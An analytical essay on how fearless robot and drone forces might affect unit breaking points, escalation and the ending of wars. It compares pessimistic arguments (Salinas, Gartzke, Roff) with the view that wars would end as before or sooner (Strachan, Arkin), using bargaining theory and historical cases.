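# Armies That Do Not Break: How Robot Forces Could Change Escalation and the Ending of Wars

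## What a breaking point is and how wars end

A battalion attacking a defended hill will usually halt, dig in, fall back, surrender or run after losing some fraction of its soldiers, before all of them are dead or wounded. Military analysts call this moment the unit's breakpoint, or breaking point. Armed robots feel no fear, so in principle they can go on attacking or defending until the enemy has destroyed them all or their commander recalls them. Salinas (2024), a serving US Army officer who led soldiers in Afghanistan, argues in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* that human units have usually withdrawn or surrendered long before they lost the ability to resist, but that autonomous weapons will normally fight to the last machine.

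If wars end largely because soldiers give up, armies that never give up could fight longer and bloodier wars. Such armies might matter much less if wars end for other reasons. No two armies have yet fought a war mainly with robots, so most of the evidence comes by analogy from human wars, mathematical models of combat, and Ukraine, where drones and ground robots (uncrewed ground vehicles, armed or not) work alongside soldiers.

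### What counts as breaking

Dorothy Kneeland Clark, an analyst at Johns Hopkins University's Operations Research Office, gave the first working definition of a breakpoint in a 1954 study of infantry battalions. The Dupuy Institute's *What Is A Breakpoint?* (2018) reprints it. Clark defined the breakpoint as the moment when a unit loses its combat effectiveness, meaning it can no longer carry out its mission. Her "mission" is only the task in the unit's current orders, such as taking or holding a position.

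A breaking point is harder to find than to define. A change of orders is an unreliable sign, because orders change for many reasons. A healthy unit may have to stop because a neighbouring battalion has failed and going on would expose its flank. Intelligence officers may have underestimated the enemy. An attack can be called off for political reasons, as in May 1951, when General Ridgway had to cancel a major offensive in Korea. A commander can also misjudge his own unit, pulling out a battalion that could have held for much longer or recognising a collapse hours after it happened. Clark therefore searched the records for what each battalion did, regardless of its orders, and sorted the cases into four groups.

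| What happened to the battalion | Cases |
|---|---|
| Attack stalled or fell back in partial disorder; the unit reorganised within 4 to 24 hours and attacked again | 9 |
| Attack gave way to defence; the unit needed at least a few days to recover | 21 |
| Defence gave way to an ordered withdrawal, because of the unit's own condition | 13 |
| Defence collapsed | 5 |

Clark had expected battalions that collapsed to have suffered very heavy losses, but most had not. Their average casualties were only slightly higher than those of battalions that had merely switched from attack to defence. She dropped the collapsed battalions as unrepresentative because four of the five cases came from a single engagement, in which bad weather, difficult terrain and heavy artillery fire had probably caused much of the damage.

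Breaking therefore covers much more than panic. A rout or a surrender is a breakpoint, but so is an attack that bogs down for a day or an orderly retreat forced by the enemy. Because the word is so loose, *Forced Changes of Combat Posture* (Fain, Anderson and colleagues, 1988), a study for the US Army, uses "forced change of posture" instead. A force's posture is what its commander and troops immediately intend to do about the enemy: attack, defend, delay or withdraw. A change is forced when enemy action causes it, directly or indirectly, and it almost always makes the posture less aggressive. The study notes that some people use "breakpoint" for any such change and others only for collapse or rout, which is probably the more common usage. Two writers can easily disagree about how often units break because one is counting halts and the other is counting routs.

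Wargames tend to set the breaking point at a fixed level of strength. In C-WAM, a US Army wargame described in the Dupuy Institute's *C-WAM 4 (Breakpoints)* (2018), a ground unit below 50% strength can only defend, and one below 30% leaves the game. Such rules assume that a force gives up when its casualties reach a certain percentage, an assumption that Helmbold examined in *Decision in Battle* (1971). The assumption is doubtful because, according to Woodford's *Breakpoints in U.S. Army Doctrine*, the only two known studies of breakpoints suggest that casualties alone seldom explain them.

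Clark's definition does not mention fear, so soldiers and robots differ less than they first seem to. A robot platoon reaches a breakpoint when it has lost too many machines to carry out its mission of holding a trench, or when its commander pulls it back because of enemy fire. Robots could, however, remove the gap between what a unit is still physically able to do and what its members are still willing to do. Much of the argument depends on how wide that gap usually is in human units, which is an empirical question.

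### What a machine force is

In a machine force, the front-line fighters are robots or drones. Some are remotely piloted by a person behind the front who watches a video feed and steers. Others are autonomous, meaning that software finds and attacks targets without a person controlling each step. Many real weapons will fall in between, such as a drone that a person pilots for most of the flight and software controls for the last stretch.

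Remotely piloted and autonomous forces might break in different ways. A remotely piloted force still has people in it who can lose the will to fight. Salinas points out that drone pilots suffer from killing and from long hours of watching their targets, and that some develop post-traumatic stress disorder. Pilots can also tire or refuse to fight, and an enemy who finds them can kill them. An autonomous force has far fewer such people, and fuel and hardware wear limit its endurance. A commander, or whoever wrote the machines' instructions, then decides whether to stop.

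Remotely piloted and autonomous forces belong in the same discussion because both put machines under fire at the front in place of people, who can decide that they have had enough. The wreck of one machine does not frighten the machine next to it. Autonomous forces also remove the pilot. Someone who thinks that wars depend on the nerve of people under fire should expect some change from remotely piloted forces and a bigger one from autonomous ones.

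### Units, armies and governments

Three different things can give way in a war, and arguments about robots often slide from one to another without notice.

A unit breaks when it can no longer carry out its task. Units often break, on the winning side as well as the losing one, and most of the battalions in Clark's sample were back in action or still defending soon afterwards.

An army collapses when it can no longer fight as an organised body, even if most of its soldiers are still alive. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had something like this in mind when he wrote of the "annihilation" of an army. Strachan (2026) explains in *How Do Wars End?* that Clausewitz meant an army ceased to exist because it turned into a rabble during the pursuit after a battle, not because the victors killed everyone in it.

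A government agrees to stop fighting when it accepts a ceasefire, a settlement or a demand for surrender. This is a political decision, usually made by people far from the battlefield.

Each of these can happen without the others. The Soviet Union lost 3 million men between June and December 1941 and fought on. In 1918 the German government decided to negotiate while its army was still in France, intact and claiming to be undefeated. Japanese soldiers in the Second World War rarely surrendered, and Japan still lost. Strachan adds that the population has its own view of when to stop. Peoples under French occupation kept resisting Napoleon after their rulers had come to terms with him. In 1917 war-weary peoples turned towards revolution as a way out of the war while their governments resolved to fight on.

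How much robot armies would change the way wars end depends on how strongly the breaking of units leads governments to stop fighting. If broken units usually add up to a collapsed army, and a collapsed army usually brings its government to terms, then a force that does not break removes one of the main ways that wars end. But if governments mostly stop for other reasons, such as money, allies, hunger at home or a judgment about which side will run out first, then the courage of troops matters less, and so does replacing them with machines. The few cases above show that the link can fail, but not how often it holds.

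### How wars end

War termination is the process by which fighting stops. It differs from conflict resolution, which removes the causes of the war and the hostility it created. When Britain and its allies left Afghanistan, the war ended for them, but Strachan observes that this resolved nothing for the Afghans.

Wars stop in a few basic ways:

- **Settlement.** The sides agree on terms, or at least on a ceasefire, while both could still fight.
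- **Capitulation.** One side gives up and accepts more or less what the other demands.
- **Conquest.** One side takes what it wants by force and leaves nobody able to object. Rome ended its wars with Carthage in 146 BC by destroying the city and killing or enslaving its people.
- **Exhaustion.** One or both sides run short of men, money, weapons or public support. Fighting then dies down by itself or pushes the sides into one of the other endings.

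The boundaries between types of ending are blurry. Strachan argues that every war ends with some negotiation, even when the victor has demanded unconditional surrender. In 1945, for example, the Japanese government received a reassurance that the emperor would stay. In the *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook*, Kreutz (2021) sorts the armed conflicts of 1946 to 2019, including civil wars, into peace agreements, ceasefires, victories for either side, cases in which one party ceased to exist, and "low activity", where battle deaths fell below 25 a year. Capitulation counts as a victory. Exhaustion has no category of its own and may be recorded as low activity, as may successful offensives and groups that changed their methods.

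According to *Words of War* (Min), two-thirds of wars between states over the last two centuries ended through negotiated agreement. A government may well sign an agreement because its army has just been routed, so this figure does not show how often wars end without an army breaking. *Talking While Fighting* (Min, 2020), which uses daily records of negotiation in every interstate war since 1816, found that negotiations have been more frequent in wars since 1945 but are much worse predictors of the war's end. Some governments negotiate insincerely, to gain political support or time to rebuild their forces.

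Escalation is an increase in the violence, targets, weapons or area of a war. One side may escalate to force the other to negotiate, but threats of escalation can also prolong a war. Strachan thinks that Russia's nuclear threats made Ukraine's Western allies cautious, so that under the Biden administration they did enough to keep Ukraine fighting but too little for it to win. A war can become longer without becoming more violent, or more violent and shorter, so the effect of robots on a war's violence has to be assessed separately from their effect on its length.

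### War as failed bargaining

Most political scientists who study how wars start and end now treat war as a kind of bargaining. The classic statement is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Both sides lose lives and money in a war, whoever wins, so if the two governments could foresee the outcome, they could agree on it at once and avoid those losses. The stronger side should get better terms, but both should prefer the deal to fighting. The settlements that both sides prefer to war are called the bargaining range. Fearon argues that under very broad conditions this range is not empty, which leaves the question of why governments fight at all.

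One answer is that the sides disagree about who would win. Each knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and neither can simply share them. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) gives the example of battle plans. Showing them to the enemy might persuade him to concede, but it would also ruin the plans. Resolve, meaning how much a side will endure for what is at stake, is also hard to communicate. Every government has a reason to claim that it will never give in, so its opponent has a reason to discount the claim.

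The other main answer is a commitment problem, in which the sides cannot trust each other to keep a deal. If one side expects to be stronger in five years, it will be tempted to break today's agreement then, and the other side, expecting this, may prefer to fight now. Fearon also considers disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a holy site, but finds this explanation less convincing because governments can usually compensate each other in some other way.

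The same reasoning applies to the end of a war. According to Lake and Wan, fighting stops when the obstacles that caused it are gone. Battles help settle disagreements about strength and resolve because they produce evidence that is hard to fake. When a division falls apart under attack, both governments learn something they could not have learned through diplomacy. On this view, a unit's breaking can matter a great deal even when the army as a whole can still fight. Battles do much less to solve a commitment problem, since a side can know the balance of forces and still not believe its enemy's promises.

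The bargaining view has known weaknesses. It treats each state as a single, fairly rational decision-maker. Fearon deliberately left aside the case in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, although he considered that case very important in practice. The case becomes more pressing with robots, which could reduce the number of lives lost at home. Strachan stresses that war also changes what governments want, so what they are bargaining over changes too.

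The theory also does not imply an early peace. In the spring of 2025 the United States tried to broker an end to the war in Ukraine, but the two sides could not even agree on whether to begin with a ceasefire, as Ukraine wanted, or go straight to a settlement, as Russia wanted. *Why Ukraine Shouldn't Negotiate with Putin* (2025) argues that bargaining models themselves predict that such talks will fail. *Exploring War Termination in the Russo-Ukraine War* (2025), in Small Wars Journal, draws on the political scientist H. E. Goemans to reach a similar diagnosis, blaming commitment problems, domestic politics and the way battlefield results change each side's aims. Soldiers' unwillingness to quit is not among these obstacles, though some of the obstacles might have shifted if soldiers had quit.

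### Where the two views part

Some writers expect robot forces to make wars longer and harsher, while others expect wars to end much as they do now, or sooner. Both groups can accept that robots do not panic, but they disagree about what follows from that.

Some of the open questions are historical. How often do human units break from fear, and how often because they are outflanked, outnumbered or out of ammunition? Have wars ended because armies broke, and what happened in the wars where soldiers would not or could not give up? Other questions concern the machines. A robot force still needs pilots, mechanics, radio links and factories, and it may have breaking points there. It is also unclear whether losing machines would hurt a government enough, or reveal enough about its chances, to make it settle.

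An enemy who cannot frighten a robot force may try to cause fear elsewhere, by attacking cities or power stations or, in a war between nuclear powers, by using nuclear weapons. If he decides to surrender instead, a person or software on the other side must be able to recognise this and stop the machines.

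## The case that machine forces would make wars longer and harsher

The pessimistic view combines two arguments with different starting points. Salinas starts from soldiers under fire, whose fear and exhaustion cut battles short. Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, starts from the cost of war, which machines lower. In its strongest form the combined case has six steps:

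1. Human units usually stop fighting while they still have the means to go on, largely because of fear, fatigue and stress.
2. Machines feel none of these, so a machine force fights until the enemy destroys it or its commander recalls it.
3. A government that loses machines instead of soldiers faces less pressure at home to stop a war, and has less reason not to start one.
4. Battles between machines show which side has the better force, but reveal little about how much either side would endure.
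5. A government that has lost its machines can refuse the winner's terms and build more.
6. A side that wants a decision will therefore look for people to hurt away from the battlefield.

Salinas makes the argument about fear, and Gartzke makes the argument about what battles reveal and what a loser can do next. Both expect governments to find war easier to bear. Either argument could be wrong without the other being wrong. If human units mostly break because they are outflanked or run out of ammunition, replacing them with machines would remove a much weaker limit on fighting than Salinas thinks, but Gartzke's argument would still hold. If losing machines turned out to hurt a country badly, Gartzke's argument would weaken, but Salinas could still be right about the battlefield.

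### Fear as a brake on battle

Salinas writes that fear, fatigue, stress and hesitation ruin battle plans. Some soldiers freeze in combat, for a few seconds or for the whole action, and attacks pause while medics evacuate the wounded. Autonomous machines would not freeze and would need no medics. In defence, human units so rarely hold to the last man that Thermopylae and the Alamo are still remembered. Salinas thinks machines would do so routinely and could make defence even deadlier than machine guns and artillery did in the First World War.

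Robot forces that do not break would make battles more destructive. A human unit that withdraws after losing a third of its strength saves the rest and spares the enemy the losses of finishing it off. If it fought on, both sides would probably lose more. Machines would also remove a restraint on atrocities, since they would not refuse an unlawful order or hesitate to fire into a crowd of protesters.

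It is harder to show from the same premises that wars would last longer. A defender that never withdraws should hold out for longer, but an attacker that never stalls should reach its objectives sooner. Salinas expects attacks to succeed with unprecedented speed, and he does not say which effect would be larger. His argument for longer wars is mostly about domestic politics. Leaders may use force less cautiously when no lives are at risk. He suggests that nobody will march to bring "our machines" home, and that a public that sees no coffins will tolerate a war for longer, especially a small one.

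Salinas draws on his combat experience and on famous battles, but gives no data on how often or why units break. He compares his warning to the atomic bomb scientists' fear that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and admits that his fear could prove just as mistaken.

### Why cheap fighting settles less

*Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) builds on the bargaining theory of war and distinguishes between the capability of each side's forces and each side's resolve, both of which a battle can reveal.

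He illustrates the difference with a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets have replaced real war with a computer simulation. The computer works out who would have died, and those citizens walk into disintegration booths. Such a war tests resolve, because eventually one planet can no longer bear the deaths, but it shows nothing about which planet would win a real war. Robot war, by contrast, tests capability. It tests resolve only if the machines are valuable compared with what the sides are fighting over, and governments buy military robots largely because losing them matters less than losing people.

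Gartzke also argues that destroying robots leaves the disagreement behind a war unresolved. The two sides can estimate fairly well what each other's machines are worth. If machines were all they stood to lose, they could predict their losses and agree on a deal that avoided them. The fact that they are fighting suggests that they disagree about something else, such as how many lives the other side would give up for a province, and they learn little about that by destroying robots.

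He expects conflict to become more frequent, because a government needs less political support for a fight that puts few of its people at risk. He also expects it to become less decisive. Much of the additional fighting would be small, with rivals using machines more or less continuously to wear each other down. Occasionally a skirmish could escalate because a leader misjudged how far the other side would go.

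Gartzke's argument depends on a country losing less when its machines are destroyed than when its soldiers are killed. He would reach the same conclusions even if machines panicked as often as soldiers. If a country could not bear to lose its machines, sending them to war would reveal about as much resolve as sending a human army, however fearless the machines were. The argument therefore covers remotely piloted forces, his main subject, as well as autonomous ones.

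### Robots against humans

In Gartzke's first scenario, one side fights with robots and the other with people. He counts American drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen as early examples and predicts that automation will make such wars longer.

The weaker side in these wars usually cares more about the outcome because it is fighting at home, while the stronger side has better forces and less at stake. Robots widen both gaps by making the stronger side harder to beat and revealing its dislike of casualties. The weaker side may even suspect that its opponent joined the war only because it expected few casualties. Open battle then makes no sense for the weaker side, which would lose people while destroying machines that the other side can replace. So its fighters avoid decisive engagements, hide in cities and wait. Holding out shows their resolve, and the stronger side can show its own only by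 staying too.

Meanwhile they look for someone they can hurt, such as leaders, supply crews, allies or the enemy's population. Gartzke's example is Somalia in 1993, where a warlord's forces killed 18 Americans and President Clinton decided to withdraw.

In the same scenario, some wars might be shorter or never happen. A weaker opponent that does not care very much will concede, perhaps without fighting. A stronger government with little at stake may withdraw after modest losses, as in Somalia, if the enemy can inflict any. The prediction of longer wars therefore fits best where the weaker side is determined but cannot easily kill anyone whose death would matter to the government sending the machines.

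Gartzke also thinks robots could revive military occupation. Controlling a hostile population takes many soldiers, and he believes this expense helped end European colonialism. Ground robots that patrol cheaply would reduce that expense. An occupier that loses few soldiers also has less reason to leave, so robot occupation may be one of the more plausible ways machines could prolong a conflict.

### Robots against robots

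In the second scenario, both countries field robot armies, and one army destroys the other. Gartzke argues that the loser then decides what happens next.

If the stakes are small, the side that loses its robots may accept modest concessions, and the war could end quickly with hardly any deaths. If the stakes are large, losing its robots does not force it to give in, because it still has its government, its people and, for now, its factories. It can look for allies and build better robots. Gartzke compares this with 1991, when American-led bombing wrecked much of Iraq but did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait.

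The winner then has to offer generous terms or attack something else. The obvious target is the factories that would build the next army. But a country that has lost its factories can still refuse to give in, and Gartzke argues that the winner will then be tempted to kill people, as the Allies did with their bombers in the Second World War.

His prediction about duration is less simple than in the first scenario. The battles might be short, but the dispute would last much longer. He sees the same pattern in the wars between Israel and its neighbours and between India and Pakistan, where quick campaigns left quarrels that flared up again after the loser had rearmed. But he thinks wars with heavy loss of life tend to settle disputes.

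That contrast is one of the weaker parts of the argument, because great bloodshed does not guarantee an early or decisive end. The Iran–Iraq War, one of the bloody wars that Gartzke sets against the quick ones, lasted eight years and ended in a ceasefire with the border roughly where it had been. He also allows that robot armies could become too important to risk. Britain and Germany kept their battle fleets mostly in port during the First World War for a similar reason. Governments in that position might send people to the front again or not go to war at all.

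He acknowledges that he has no examples to guide him, and relies on theory and on analogies with strategic bombing, the neutron bomb and non-lethal weapons. Most of his historical cases involve advanced weapons used against people, which gives some support to the first scenario but much less to the second.

### Forever wars

Americans use the phrase "forever wars" for the long campaigns that followed the attacks of September 2001. Dimitri Simes Jr. made an early argument that robots would prolong such wars in *Artificial Intelligence Will Make Our Forever Wars Truly Forever*, which he wrote for The American Conservative while American troops were still fighting in Afghanistan. He argued that the damage wars do to a country's security and standing is real but too remote for most voters to feel. Once machines took over the fighting, politicians would find it easier to persuade voters to support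 a war that nobody could win. He expected artificial intelligence to make the war in Afghanistan easier to maintain, but the United States left in 2021. This is only weak evidence against him, since the system he had in mind mainly stored data and soldiers were still doing the fighting.

In *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Michael Ferguson, a US Army officer and historian, expects machine wars to be easier to start and harder to finish, because a government that loses fewer of its own people faces less pressure to stop. He points out that the United States launched at least 108 air strikes in Somalia between 2017 and 2019, killing about 800 members of the militant group al-Shabaab, and that American policy in Africa hardly comes up in presidential debates.

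Ferguson, however, thinks both sides will need large numbers of soldiers again once the enemy has found countermeasures or caught up technologically. A war that began with few soldiers could then become an ordinary war of attrition, perhaps one that the public refuses to accept. This forecast is gloomy, but it differs from Salinas's because people return to the front with all their usual fears.

Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, links the battlefield to politics more closely than the others do. A state that depends on soldiers has to take into account that they can refuse to fight. Draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny have all occurred in the war in Ukraine, and Severini calls them "solved problems when robots predominate". He attributes forever wars to a gap between military effort and its political consequences at home. He does see the firms that build and run the machines acquiring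 leverage. Elon Musk, for instance, denied Ukraine the use of his Starlink satellite network in the waters off Crimea. But Severini thinks that such firms do not yet coordinate their objections well enough to act as a check.

Other writers find that this is already happening in civil wars. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) reports that the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023, and the number of armed groups launching drone attacks from 6 to 91. Drones give rebels cheap air power and let foreign governments intervene without risking their own troops. They also make it hard for either side to advance unseen, which favours stalemate. The paper suggests that access to cheap drones may have made Ethiopia's government less willing to negotiate. As a counterexample, it cites Azerbaijan, which used drones to win quickly against Armenian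 forces that had poor defences against them.

Mediators often look for a "mutually hurting stalemate", the point at which every party sees that it cannot win and cannot bear to continue. In *Sabotage from Afar* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Zaid Al-Ali, who has supported peace talks in the Middle East and North Africa for more than ten years, argues that drones can produce a "stalemate without the hurt". In Sudan, they allowed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army, to survive after losing the capital and to strike the army's airbases. The foreign governments behind such campaigns spend little and can deny being involved, so they feel no urgency to negotiate or even to say what they want. Leaders on all sides can also keep believing that the next upgrade will bring victory.

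Civilians in Sudan still suffer from the war, while the foreign sponsors who help to keep it going do not. This supports Gartzke's claim that wars drag on when the people who could stop them suffer little from them. It does not test Salinas's claim, because human fighters still do much of the fighting in these wars and can still run away.

Several of these writers assume that wars will be more numerous if they are easier to wage. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that a technology that reduces deaths in each war could still increase total deaths if it led to enough additional wars. However, RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) describes the effect of uncrewed weapons on leaders' readiness to use force as unclear.

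Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works on artificial intelligence, agrees in Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* (2026) that removing casualties could make it easier to start wars or drag them out, but he thinks political pressure would take a different form. Legislators who once argued about casualties would argue about debt, shortages of computer chips and interceptor missiles, and whether industry can replace machines as fast as the enemy destroys them. If he is right, machine wars would still put governments under pressure, though perhaps later and from different people.

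### Wars without a moral cost

Philosophers in the just war tradition, which asks when war is permissible and how armies may fight it, have a related worry. Darrel Moellendorf argues that a state must end a war when the moral costs of continuing are out of proportion to its original aims. Tragbar argues in *The Challenge of Autonomous Weapons for War Termination* that autonomous weapons undermine this rule. If they spare soldiers and hit only legitimate targets, as their supporters promise, the moral costs stay low however long the war lasts, and the rule never requires a state to stop. The war continues for as long as a government can obtain and afford the weapons, which also means that only rich countries can fight "clean" wars.

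The argument depends on robot forces keeping deaths low, as promised. If the machines kill many enemy soldiers or civilians, the war again does serious moral harm and Moellendorf's rule applies as before, although a government that loses none of its own people may be slow to take that harm into account. If the machines kill almost nobody, a long war is still wasteful and frightening, but it is not harsh in the way Salinas fears.

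Heather Roff, a scholar of international ethics, brings the problem forward to the decision to go to war. Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, considers the easiest case to justify, in which a country defends itself against an unjust attacker and sends only autonomous weapons. The defence looks proportionate, because it protects the country's rights at no cost in its own soldiers' lives. Roff objects that this counts only the first round. A government has to add up benefits and harms over every later stage as well:

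$$P=\sum_{i=0}^{N}\big(b(T_i)-h(T_i)\big)$$

Here $b(T_i)$ is the benefit at stage $T_i$ that belongs to the just cause, and $h(T_i)$ is all the harm the government can foresee at that stage. The war is proportionate only if $P$ is at least zero. What happens in later rounds depends on how the country fights the first one, so a choice that seems nearly harmless at the start can make $P$ negative.

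Roff expects this for two reasons. The enemy's people will take the use of machines to mean that their lives are not worth risking a soldier for, and their hatred will make a settlement less likely and the war longer. Other countries will also want such weapons, and because wars will be easier, there will be more of them. She concludes that even a country with a just cause may have to put its own soldiers in danger. She knows that many readers will find it perverse to risk soldiers when machines could go instead, but she answers that the machines seem to save lives only if the government leaves out later deaths.

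Roff calls her argument conjectural. She bases it on evidence that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia bred hostility and helped militants recruit, and on research, some of it about civil wars, that links distrust to longer wars. The strikes killed people who could not hit back at the United States. Two robot armies destroying each other on uninhabited land would not give either population the same grievance, so her argument, like Gartzke's examples, is more persuasive about robots fighting humans than about robots fighting robots.

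## The case that wars would end as before, or sooner

The opposite case looks past the front line to the governments, economies and populations behind it. No single author defends all of it. Put together, it makes five claims:

1. Governments end wars, and modern wars turn on economic and social exhaustion more than on battle.
2. A commander can recall robots with an order, while nobody can control soldiers who have panicked.
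3. Stocks of machines run out, and machine losses are easier to count and forecast than morale, so the two sides may agree sooner on who is winning.
4. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot.
5. People still stand behind the machines, and they can still break.

Strachan makes the claim about exhaustion, but he writes about war in general, not robots. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the argument about holding fire in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He wanted to reduce civilian deaths, not to predict how long wars would last. The rest of the case is a reconstruction from bargaining theory and from what both men write about human armies.

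### Why wars outlast their battles

Strachan argues that a battle could settle a war in the eighteenth century because both sides accepted that the winner had gained legal rights. Even then, battles often failed to do so, and the War of the Spanish Succession went on for nine years after the Duke of Marlborough won at Blenheim in 1704. After the French Revolution, whole peoples joined in wars and could continue or restart them after their armies had lost. Since then, the outcome has depended more and more on which side's economy and society wear out first, and battles have rarely decided wars by themselves.

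The Battle of the Marne in 1914 saved France and committed Germany to a long war that its economy was not equipped to fight. It therefore did much to decide who would lose, while making the war longer. Huge losses did not make the governments settle either. In December 1916, after Verdun and the Somme, President Woodrow Wilson asked the warring states for their aims, and their answers showed no common ground.

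On this account, a war ends when the losing side concludes that more fighting will not bring what it hoped for, and the winning side concludes that it will gain more by settling than by fighting on. The winner must also offer terms the loser can accept, as Bismarck did with Austria in 1866. None of this requires troops to run away, since a government whose robots were still fighting could reach the same conclusion by looking at its debts, factories and allies' patience.

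Strachan lists hunger, economic deprivation and personal loss among the strains that made peoples war-weary in 1917, but he does not separate their effects. Machines would spare a country much of the personal loss, at least while the enemy attacked only machines. If grief did most to wear populations down, his argument supports the pessimists, because a society that loses robots would take longer to tire. If money, food and industry mattered more, machine wars might last about as long as human ones, or end sooner if they used up industrial goods faster. The historian Niall Ferguson disagrees with Strachan and thinks that mass surrenders decided both world wars, which would make soldiers' willingness to fight important again.

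### Cobden's prediction

The hope that a war of material would be short is much older than robots. Richard Cobden, the English politician who led the campaign for free trade in the 1840s, expected a war between two great nations to consume so much material and destroy so much property that the losses would soon bring "the combatants to reason" or leave them with nothing to fight with. As Gartzke points out in quoting this forecast, Cobden did not mention casualties, which makes it unusually close to a prediction about machine war.

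Lord Welby, an admirer who wrote the preface to the 1903 edition of *The Political Writings of Richard Cobden*, conceded that events had not justified Cobden's hopes for peace, though he added that other statesmen had done no better. Shortly before the Peace of Amiens in 1802, William Pitt thought Britain could pay for only one more year of war, yet it found the money to fight until 1815. British ministers expected the South African War of 1899 to last a few months and cost £10 million. It lasted nearly three years and cost £250 million. The First World War consumed material on a scale Cobden had never seen, and it lasted more than four years. *Capitalism, war and internationalism in the thought of Richard Cobden* (1979) remarks that after such wars it is hard to understand how people once expected industry to bring peace.

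Cobden's prediction may have failed partly because the industry that made war more destructive also made states richer, so they could replace far more of what they lost. By Welby's own figures, British exports rose from £160 million to £283 million a year between 1864 and the start of the twentieth century, and the income assessed for tax roughly doubled. Cobden was half right, since on Strachan's account exhaustion did decide the great industrial wars, but it took years. Robots are industrial goods too, and a country that can build them quickly could postpone its exhaustion in the same way.

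### Counting machines

If governments fight partly because they disagree about who would win, anything that makes strength easier to measure should help them settle. Morale is hard to measure, and in Clark's study casualty figures would not have shown which battalions were about to collapse. Robots don't flee, so the strength of a force with 60 of its 100 machines left is easier to judge from the number remaining.

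Each side could then try to work out when the other will run out. If a force has $S$ machines, loses $L$ a month and receives $P$ new ones, it lasts about

$$T=\frac{S}{L-P}$$

months, provided that losses exceed production. Suppose a country has 10,000 robots, loses 1,500 a month and builds 1,000. It will run out in 20 months. If it is really building 1,300 a month, it will last 50 months, and at 1,500 it will never run out. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem. When production nearly keeps up with losses, a small mistake about the enemy's factories becomes a large mistake about the length of the war, and each government has good reason to hide what its factories can do.

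Past forecasts of when an enemy would be exhausted are not encouraging. Strachan describes how Sir Charles Callwell, the British Army's director of military operations, calculated in January 1915 that Germany could not keep up its strength for more than six months. Lord Kitchener, the secretary of war, then told the war council that Germany would be exhausted by early 1917. A British trench newspaper, *The Wipers Times*, mocked such calculations in 1916 by starting with 12 million German fighting men and subtracting until only 16 were left on the Western Front. In Vietnam the US Army was producing 14,000 pounds of reports a day by 1967, and the number of enemy dead became its main measure of progress by default. Commanders came under political pressure to inflate the body count, which would have been a poor guide to the war even if it had been accurate.

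Those were counts of people. The Allied bombing of Germany is a closer parallel. German industrial production peaked in the summer of 1944, more than two years after the air offensive began, although the Allies had expected the bombing to make it collapse at some point.

Machine losses could therefore plausibly lead to earlier agreement when neither side can rebuild quickly, as with a small fleet of expensive robots. The claim is much weaker for cheap drones that many workshops can make. As Gartzke argues, two governments that agreed about their stocks might still disagree about resolve.

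### Recall and panic

A unit that panics cannot hold its position, withdraw in good order or keep to a truce. Arkin quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer's remark that fear and hysteria in combat "press us toward fearful measures and criminal behavior". A government with robots might avoid this problem. It could stop an attack at a fixed hour, pull its machines back ten kilometres as a sign of good faith, and send them forward again if the enemy cheated. That control would make a ceasefire easier to offer and less risky to accept.

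Human armies usually stop when their governments tell them to, however, so the gain is limited to forces that have lost their discipline. Disobedience has also sometimes restrained commanders. Strachan notes that French soldiers in the First World War disobeyed orders to fight to the last man and the last round, and that their generals accepted this. After the mutinies of 1917, the French commander, Philippe Pétain, punished his men less severely than the army had earlier in the war and tried to conciliate them, concessions that robots would not have forced on him.

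Obedient machines would shorten a war when the government wants to stop before its troops do, and lengthen it when the troops would have stopped first. But they can obey an order to stop only if it reaches them, and Robert Sparrow points out in *Robots and Respect* that one military reason for building autonomous weapons is that they can keep working where communications fail.

### Holding fire

A soldier who cannot tell whether a figure in a doorway is a fighter or a farmer may shoot, because waiting could get him killed. Arkin argues that a robot does not need self-preservation as its main drive, or at all, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain. If it waits too long, its side loses a machine. In a shorter version of the argument for IEEE Spectrum, he calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy and says robots could take on risk to protect civilians, which armies teach soldiers to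 do but some find difficult.

Arkin supports the comparison with evidence about soldiers' behaviour. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property when it was not necessary. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so, and troops who had lost a member of their team committed more violations. Robots need not feel anger or want revenge. Arkin has also written that he does not favour lethal autonomous weapons as such, and that he is concerned about civilians if wars keep happening.

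The argument that restraint could bring an earlier peace is reconstructed here. Roff expects machines to make the enemy's people hate the side that sends them, which would make a settlement harder. But machines that killed far fewer civilians might cause less hatred. They might also make a ceasefire more stable, because a nervous sentry who fires at a shadow can restart the fighting, while a robot could wait.

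The philosopher Sparrow objects that a robot must be able to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. Waiting helps only if the robot can use the extra time to find out which it is looking at. Sparrow thought many of these judgments would require human-level intelligence. AI has improved greatly since he wrote, which weakens his objection somewhat, though an enemy can still try to deceive a machine.

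Arkin replies to such critics that a robot only has to do better than human soldiers, who often behave badly. Sparrow accepts that robots might do better in restricted settings, such as fighting submarines, aircraft or tanks in a defined area with few civilians. He doubts that this comparison is the right standard where civilians are at risk, because a soldier could not justify negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by showing that other soldiers kill three. He also shares the pessimists' worry that governments will go to war more readily with weapons that spare their own troops.

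There is another problem with using Arkin's argument to predict shorter wars. He says a robot can hold fire, but whether it does depends on the people who program and command it. A commander in a hurry may prefer that it shoot. Arkin also writes that a commander could use robots "in a self-sacrificing manner" without reservation, which is what Salinas fears. Because a robot has no drive to protect itself, it can wait for a civilian to leave, but it can also keep attacking when soldiers would have stopped.

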